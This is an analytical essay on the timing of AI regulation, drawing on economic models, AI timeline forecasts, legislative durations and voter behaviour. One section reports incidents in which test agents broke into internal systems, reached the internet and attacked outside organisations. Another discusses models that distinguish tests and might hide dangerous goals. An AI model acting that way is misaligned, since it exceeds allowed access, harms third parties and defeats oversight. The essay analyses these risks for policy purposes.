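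Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company scales up a technology that nobody can scale back. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, but it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can scale up and adjusting the cap as it learns. The regulator does not need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. If the company goes slower than the cap, its caution benefits everyone else too, so the regulator only has to stop it from going too fast.

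They also show that, under their assumptions, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would be a rough version of this policy if an agency adjusted its length as evidence came in. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure and limit how far the company has gone. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, similarly concludes that the regulator should tighten or loosen quotas as its beliefs change.

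### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings the same small risk of extinction each year. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If a tenfold rise in income makes them only slightly better off, they should not accept much risk of death to get it. The answer also depends on whether the benefit of extra consumption has an upper limit, as Acemoglu and Lensman note. But if AI also lowers death rates, the risk worth taking becomes much larger, because people would then be risking their lives for the chance to live longer.

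*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) bases its case on how much longer people could live. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give them about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40.

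When Bostrom assumes that delay can make AI safer, he finds that some waiting is often worthwhile, but usually no more than a few years. Waiting achieves little if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have an AI that is ready to become a superintelligence, because researchers can then study the actual system. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also finds that deciding in response to safety tests is better than fixing a launch date in advance, which supports the use of triggers.

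The 97% figure counts only the life expectancy of people alive today, and Bostrom says he has left future generations for later work. It also makes a 3% chance of long life for everyone equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called Bostrom's position "abhorrent".

Counting future generations can make it better to wait when it would otherwise be better to launch. An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In that model, it is worth waiting as long as the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 81%, a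 proportional gain of 1.25%. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, someone who counts future generations should wait. But Bostrom's 40-year life expectancy implies that each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying that year, so someone who counts only people alive today should launch.

Someone who cares only about people alive today may still want strong rules ready. The most productive part of Bostrom's pause might last only weeks or months, so a government that doesn't already have the legal power to order a pause when that period begins would probably miss it. Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help, which in the worked example would lower *e*′.

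### How much safety a delay buys

All of these arguments for delay depend on someone using the extra time well. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be. In his model, a laboratory divides its growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on that risk and also a limit on delay, to keep a rival from taking the lead.

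Gan takes most of his key inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates all coding to one that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival needs another 12 months to catch up, which gives the regulator 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the last model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's figures, this would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory used all its computing for safety. If researchers are less than 57% as productive as that, no rule can meet both promises.

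If the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted level, one workable plan is to do only safety research for a year, then develop AI at the original pace and put all remaining computing into safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years and get nothing for the first 30 months. If safety research instead achieves nothing, a constant limit on research that makes AI more capable increases the danger, because people spend more time with each risky model.

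In the model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The best time to start is later if, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early becomes useless. Even then, pausing immediately leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe, only three percentage points more than the 27% from waiting about nine months. But in the main scenario, even a short pause begun in about the last month of the 18-month period makes things worse, because the current model is already dangerous and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce.

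These results favour erring on the early side, but "early" here means near the start of an 18-month period that begins when AI automates coding. The model does not cover a pause years before that. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys and that a regulator can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet do.

*The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that people can see a danger better as it gets closer, so work that depends on its details should wait. Early work is more valuable when it sets the direction of a field, trains people who will train others, or has steps that must be done one after another. This suggests that governments should hire experts and start treaty talks now, but wait to set the exact test that a model must pass until officials know more about the models.

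### Unknown probabilities, unbounded losses and rivals

Nobody has a reliable figure for *q*, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on one. The worked example can handle some disagreement between forecasters, because both costs rise in a straight line with *q*. A government that gives equal weight to one forecaster who says 1% and another who says 19% should act as if both had said 10%, but it still has to choose the weights. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not remove this difficulty, because its regulator also starts with a known probability that the technology is harmful.

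If *L* is infinite, both policies have an infinite expected cost and the calculation cannot rank them. A government could compare the chances of catastrophe instead, but if it cared about nothing else, even a one-in-a-billion danger would justify any sacrifice. Bostrom fears that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. If that deprived people of centuries of healthy life, *C* would be enormous too. In the example, an early rule is never worthwhile once *C* exceeds 30, however unlikely a timely warning is. Supporters of early limits therefore have a strong reason to write rules that end or loosen when developers can show that their systems are safe.

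Foreign rivals can make any rule less effective without making it cheaper. Suppose they keep developing AI, so that the early rule prevents 15% of the loss and the later one 30%. Acting now then costs 95, while waiting costs 91.3 even if the chance of a timely warning is only 0.3. The break-even chance falls to about 0.17, so waiting becomes more attractive. This is a problem for the American and British bills, which would each bind one country first.

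But *e* can change if other governments respond to what the first one does. An early rule that persuaded China to accept inspections could be far more effective than the same rule applied only at home. By the time a late rule is made, relations between the two countries might be too poor for any agreement, as Barnett fears. None of these models fully captures such responses. Gan, for instance, treats the rival as a fixed deadline.

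### Which quantities decide the matter

If the possible loss is large, the decision depends less on *q* than people assume in the public debate. Someone who puts the danger at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% should mostly agree about when to act if they agree about the other numbers. Disagreement about the probability is decisive only when one side thinks the danger is negligible.

The chance of a timely warning and the effectiveness of an early rule relative to a later one (*e*) matter more. If an early rule would be half as effective as a later one, a government facing a very large loss should wait only if it thinks the chance of a timely warning is above one half. How well the first AI laws have worked can give some idea of *e*, though none of them has had to deal with a superintelligence.

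If a legislature can easily revise an early rule and the rule does not hinder a better one, the case for acting early holds even when a timely warning is fairly likely. The case for a pause also depends on how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Companies could help by reporting how much each safety method reduces dangerous behaviour and whether it still works on their next, more capable model.

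## How much warning governments will get

In the worked example, waiting was the better choice only when the chance of a timely warning was high enough. Whether a warning is timely depends on two periods. Warning time runs from convincing evidence of a danger to the point after which action no longer helps. Lawmaking time runs from a proposal to a rule that officials enforce. If lawmaking time is longer than warning time, even a well-written rule comes too late.

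Nobody can measure in advance how much warning governments will get, because nobody knows where the point of no return is and people disagree about which evidence is convincing. But forecasters can estimate when the most worrying systems will arrive, and anyone can look up how long past laws and treaties took.

### Arrival forecasts

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives forecasts for two kinds of system. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The second is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence. They put the chance of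 that before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

These dates changed abruptly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

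The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

They then projected the trend in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Projecting staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The results span well over a year and depend heavily on evidence about a single company.

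That evidence is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR's staff included models from all developers, their estimate was 1.4. Other forecasters cannot check the finding that most changed their forecasts, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

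The acceleration may have a less alarming explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, while Anthropic's doubled in speed only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time boost a year later, and AI help with coding had little to do with it. If so, the acceleration should not cause further acceleration, and the 2027 dates are probably too early.

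### What falling loss measures

A second line of evidence, independent of Anthropic, comes from OpenAI. In November it published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, before it is trained to follow instructions. The loss measures the errors in those predictions, so lower is better.

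In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI reported, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between at each step. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

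This acceleration might also be a one-off. In another LessWrong thread, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. In about March 2026, just when the line bends, it finished a model that combined two years of delayed research. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up, and the fall should slow once it has used up the backlog.

A slow fall in loss would not have been reassuring either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Between the two releases, OpenAI made its models much more capable through later stages of training, which this measure leaves out. A government tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of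 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Loss can show that models are improving quickly, but not when one will learn to do something dangerous.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures partly to propose that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, though he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. He also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials who only count chips will therefore miss much of the progress. To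 track it, they need figures that companies can currently choose whether to publish.

### Why capable models can have slow effects

Epoch AI, the research group whose benchmarks showed no general acceleration in August, tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of those standards on average. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

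The mistakes were often ones of judgement. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but allowed the models it was studying too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in a second round in November that, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task.

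Benchmarks exaggerate how useful a model is at work because researchers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. Ordinary work also has many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a model gets each step of a ten-step job right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole job correctly only 35% of the time. An employer would still need someone to check everything, and might save little.

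The same arithmetic implies that the effects could come quickly once they start. If the model improves to 99% on each step, it completes the job 90% of the time. Epoch has already handed part of one task, making basic charts, to Claude Fable 5.1, because it usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. The top score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds. A legislature that waited for large effects on employment could see almost none for years before many arrived within a few months.

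Slow effects on the economy are also weak evidence about the danger inside AI companies. Unlike the factory owners who had to rebuild for electricity, an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and its researchers already know how. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hackers don't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI either. Employment statistics will therefore probably be among the last places where a warning about superintelligence appears.

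### How long laws and treaties take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force 39 months later, and the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, 63 months after the proposal. Treaties have taken about two to five years.

| Rule | Counted from | Until | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
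| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | Agreement to negotiate, April 2009 | In force, February 2011 | 22 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | Start of formal talks, December 1986 | In force, January 1989 | 25 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opening for signature, January 1993 | In force, April 1997 | 51 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First US draft, August 1965 | In force, March 1970 | 55 |
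| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Start of test-ban talks, October 1958 | In force, October 1963 | 59 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement on general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Powers begin, August 2026 | 63 |

The figures are only roughly comparable because their starting points differ. The count for the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves out more than a decade of negotiation. The figure for SB 53 would be 23 months if the count began with SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The table also omits failures such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

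If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive by about January 2028. If a federal bill introduced when the new Congress meets in January 2027 took as long as the EU AI Act, it would enter into force in April 2030 and would not be fully enforceable until April 2032. Only a law as quick as SB 53 would be in time, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information. The real deadline could be later, because governments might still be able to prevent a catastrophe after such an AI arrives. But the forecast would have to be wrong by several years for the EU's pace to be fast enough.

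Earlier work can greatly shorten the time it takes to bring a treaty into force. Negotiators in Moscow settled the final text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days in July 1963, and the treaty was in force within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. They could move quickly because governments had been arguing over drafts and methods of detection since 1958. New START was also relatively quick, and its negotiators could draw on about 15 years of inspections under an earlier treaty.

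### The June export-control episode

An agency that already has the power it needs can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

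The department did not have to wait for a new law, because Congress had given the executive branch power over exports long before these models existed. This is good evidence for granting some powers in advance, even if nobody intends to use them soon.

The episode is weaker evidence that governments could stop superintelligence at short notice. The department took two finished models away from customers, but it did not stop a training run or take the weights from the company. A dangerous research loop could run on computers that no customer uses. The episode also gives Narayanan and Kapoor a reason to worry about concentrated power, since officials removed a company's best products from the market without asking Congress for a rule about AI. A statute that specified in advance when officials may do this, and allowed quick court review, could be almost as fast and much less arbitrary.

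### The agent incidents and what followed

The clearest test of how governments respond to a warning came a few weeks later. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to May 2026, when AI agents in a test environment unexpectedly began using an internal software store to communicate with one another. In early July, agents broke into the store and caused an outage. Later that month, they used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get help with the hacking test they were taking. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this.

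*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

At least seven weeks passed between the first odd behaviour and the public disclosure. For most of that time only OpenAI's staff could have known that anything was wrong, and neither California's nor New York's law would have required the company to report the break-in.

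Politicians and officials then did several things that people now describe as responses, but some of them were already under way.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Did the incidents prompt it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump's order on voluntary early access | No, it came first |
| 12 June | Commerce Department's export controls | No, they came first |
| 2 August | EU gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | No, the AI Act had already set the date |
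| 8 September | UK bill to ban superintelligence | Partly: the campaign was older, but the sponsor cited the incidents |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar's bill | Partly: the sponsors cited the incidents |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Probably: companies promised that their models would not hack into systems |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee | Unclear |
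| October | EU requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes |

The European requests are the only item in the table that both followed directly from the incidents and had legal force. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, revealed them at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient. News of the requests came on 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

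The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests.

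By luck, the Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Commission had proposed the law five years earlier, for other reasons. If the incidents had happened in 2025, it could not have enforced these rules. The United States had no such law, and five months of alarm there have produced a voluntary accord and a bill that is unlikely to pass.

### Whether warning shots work

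A warning shot is an accident serious enough to alarm people but mild enough to recover from. Anyone who wants governments to wait is relying on warning shots, tests that reveal a danger in advance, or both. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to waiting. Small failures came before the large one, the damage was limited, and the company that caused it published a detailed account. OpenAI is now tightening network access, monitoring its models' written reasoning more closely and centralising how it handles incidents.

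But the small failures did not prevent the large one. OpenAI's staff had an outage to investigate in early July, and agents still attacked an outside company that month. If the people closest to a model can fail to act on a warning in time, legislators who hear about it weeks later will probably do worse.

Warnings can also be ambiguous, as Jerry Kaplan's and Amodei's opposite readings of the break-in showed. The technical report does not settle which reading is right. In it, OpenAI concludes that its product safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which suggests a failure of laboratory security that engineers know how to fix. But companies will still need to test models without safeguards, and the next model tested that way will probably be better at hacking.

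A company may also fail to notice when its models cross its own warning threshold. Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days later, after unusually deep access to the company's data. Under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, the company could have completed the wait and resumed work before anyone outside asked whether its models had crossed the threshold.

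There may be no warning shot at all if a system that was planning to take power behaved well until it could succeed. Researchers have found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, which makes good behaviour during a test less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming difficult to track. These findings do not show that dangerous systems will hide, and the 2026 agents left plenty of evidence behind. But people catch the agents that cheat clumsily on tests, so a run of clumsy incidents is weak evidence that a more capable system would also give itself away.

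### What would show that waiting is safe

Time will resolve some of these disagreements. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly, and if Anthropic got a one-time boost from reasoning, its progress should stop accelerating. The AI Futures Project's projections range from February 2027 to mid-2028. If companies still prefer their best human researchers to AI in the second half of 2028, governments will have good evidence that they have more time than the group thought. If progress keeps accelerating through 2027, or the number of Epoch's tasks that models can complete suddenly rises, a legislature starting from nothing will probably already be too late.

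Officials should not wait for these results alone, because the bad ones might arrive at the same time as the danger. They can already measure two delays. The first is the time between a model crossing a threshold and someone outside the company learning of it, which may have been about 16 weeks for Anthropic's July models. The second is the time from then until a binding order. For the European Commission, after Hugging Face, that delay is more than four months and still growing. Waiting would look much safer if both delays fell to a few days and outside evaluators regularly found dangerous abilities before release. It would look less safe if people kept finding that tests had missed abilities in models already on sale.

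A government could now test how quickly it can respond, without waiting for another accident, by running a simpler version of the rehearsals in the UK ban bill. It would give its officials a realistic test result from a frontier model, ask them to stop the next training run, and time how long they take to find someone with the legal power to do it.

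## Politicians' time in office and long-term risk

An official who has the legal power to stop a training run may still have political reasons not to do so. One is political short-termism, the tendency to favour results that voters see before the next election. If a minister delays a frontier model this year, investors and customers will complain at once. If the delay prevents a catastrophe six years later, a successor will probably be in office, and nobody will be able to prove that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

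The benefit of acting on superintelligence risk comes after the minister's next election, and voters cannot see it even then. A shorter forecast for superintelligence would remove only the first of these problems.

### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence comes from American floods, storms and droughts. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending with county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself across elections, so that permanent differences between counties could not produce the result.

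Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. These are averages, and an additional project would probably save less. As the voting results would lead one to expect, the government spent far more on relief than on preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

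Despite the word "myopic" in the title, Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that shortsightedness was not the main reason voters failed to reward preparedness. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for AI policy, because protection from a dangerous model is a shared benefit whether a government provides it early or late.

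However, election results do not show what voters want. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 American adults directly, and 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support fell only modestly after respondents read opposing arguments. Respondents give up nothing by saying this in a survey, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass about as often as others.

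They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention but do hear about relief, because it follows a disaster that is already in the news. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If this is right, voters would reward prevention if they were told about it, but politicians keep quiet because they misjudge the voters.

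Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers a less hopeful explanation. In its mathematical model, voters are fully rational but cannot observe politicians' motives. They know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish anyone who spent more. Mistrust can make this reasonable, since a conscientious politician would request a large budget for a danger nobody can see, but so would a politician with friends among the contractors. AI safety rules invite the same suspicion, because a limit on how fast the whole industry moves might protect either the public or the leading company. More information about the danger would not remove that suspicion, and voters would need some way to check whom the rule benefits.

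### Governors who cannot run again

If elections make politicians neglect the future, those who cannot stand again should take better care of it. List and Sturm (2006) tested this in *How Elections Matter*, using the term limits that many American states set for governors. They studied what 48 states spent on parks, forests, wildlife and other natural resources from 1970 to 2000.

On average, governors in their final permitted term spent about 3% more, but the effect differed between states. In the eight states where environmental groups had the most members relative to population, and where elections were close, these governors spent about 20% less. In the other states they spent about 9% more. The difference disappeared for governors who had won their last election with about two-thirds of the vote.

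List and Sturm attribute this to small groups of single-issue voters. A governor who needs every vote courts whichever group is larger, for or against conservation, and stops when re-election is no longer possible. Businesses appear to respond to this change. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) found that power plants spent less on controlling water pollution, and polluted more, when a Democratic governor could not run again.

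Conservation budgets are a small part of state spending and much of their benefit is immediate, so this is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk. It still counts against the idea that politicians would be more careful if they worried less about elections. If many people would change their vote over AI safety, an approaching election could make a politician more cautious about AI.

### When governments have accepted early costs

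Some elected governments have imposed large costs now to avoid larger ones later. The political scientist Alan Jacobs compares US and British pension reforms in *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008). In 1977 Congress and President Carter raised the payroll taxes that pay for Social Security, the US public pension. It was the largest single peacetime tax increase in the country's history up to then, costing more than 0.4% of GDP a year at first, and was expected to keep benefits stable until 2029. A second reform under President Reagan in 1983 imposed higher taxes and some benefit cuts almost at once. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform cut future pensions far more deeply but postponed most of the losses, and some cuts did not take full effect until 2010.

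The United States accepted early costs that Britain avoided, even though Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and American presidents had to bargain with Congress. Jacobs argues that organised interests, such as employers and unions, look much further ahead than most voters but first try to make somebody else pay for a long-term problem. They accept early costs when political institutions prevent this, as the American system did by letting each side block the other.

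The American reforms were only partly the result of foresight, since Congress acted in 1983 just months before Social Security would have had trouble paying full benefits on time. Congress went much further than the immediate shortage required, but the projection that the programme would stay solvent until 2060 was too optimistic by nearly three decades. *Governing for the Long Term* (Jacobs, 2011) lists this difficulty of prediction as one of three hurdles for long-term policy, along with electoral risk and interest groups that would rather shift a cost than bear it. AI companies look further ahead than most voters do, and by Jacobs's reasoning they would accept costly rules most readily when they could not pass the cost to competitors or to the public.

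Voters may also be more patient than politicians think. Jacobs and Matthews (2008, *Does Timing Matter?*) separated three reasons why people might give less weight to a distant benefit: they are impatient, they pay it little attention, or they doubt that it will arrive. In their experiment, Americans read about a plan to raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent a funding crisis in Social Security. Some read that the crisis was five years away and others that it was 40. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year version (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*).

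But the date mattered only to people with little trust in government. Those who expected politicians to keep their promises were about as willing to pay for a distant benefit as for a near one. A later experiment outside the United States also found voters less impatient than scholars had assumed, though trust made no difference there. If the main obstacle is doubt that the government will deliver, it could win support for early AI rules by showing that it will carry them out, without persuading anyone to care more about the future.

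### American opinion on superintelligence

In 2026 American politicians had polling evidence that voters were concerned about AI risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control, according to an AP-NORC survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

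Support for particular rules depends more on how the question is worded. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before the sponsors formally unveiled the bill, so voters were judging a description of it. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a smaller majority, just over half, against companies building superintelligence. Most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Some people who backed the bill may have wanted to slow development, although the bill would pause advanced development altogether.

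Voters can also have an opinion about superintelligence without treating it as a priority. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, observed that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A legislator could satisfy many of them with near-term rules against fraud and never mention superintelligence. The AP-NORC survey found little confidence in either party to manage AI. Similar mistrust made Jacobs and Matthews's subjects unwilling to pay for distant benefits.

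### The 2026 midterm elections

Politicians also had to consider donors, some of whom gave through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, wrote that the industry aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who favoured regulation.

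Together the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates, according to campaign records analysed in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill. Bores was running for Congress and lost in June.

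Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI law attracts very well-funded opponents. Bores thought the spending had "served to elevate the issue of AI". The industry seems to have become more cautious afterwards. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. Public First called it "a crushing blow". White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million of spending by crypto and AI super PACs together, and found that most of the money spent in competitive races had backed losers. But Republicans did badly for many reasons, so these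 defeats do not show that voters were punishing candidates for their views on AI. Donors can also influence laws without winning elections, if legislators drop a bill because they fear the donors' spending.

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, they will be able to summon witnesses and demand documents from AI companies without President Trump's agreement. Passing a binding law will be harder until his term ends in January 2029, because it needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

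### If superintelligence arrives before the next election

If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, the danger falls within the present term of the new House of Representatives, whose members serve until January 2029. The forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and possibly superintelligence before 2028. Most discussion of short-termism assumes that the disaster is much further away than that.

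Politicians have much more incentive to act if superintelligence is expected soon. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, the chance that it arrives within a two-year term is 5%. If the period is four years instead, the chance is 50%. A politician who cares only about what happens before the next election should therefore take the danger ten times as seriously in the second case. Someone with a very short horizon who believed the AI Futures Project's forecasts would want to act at once.

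Voters would still find it hard to see that a government had prevented a catastrophe, whether in 2027 or 2047. The costs of acting could also come within days, if share prices fell. But a politician who expected to be in office during the catastrophe would have a strong personal reason to prevent it, even without credit from voters.

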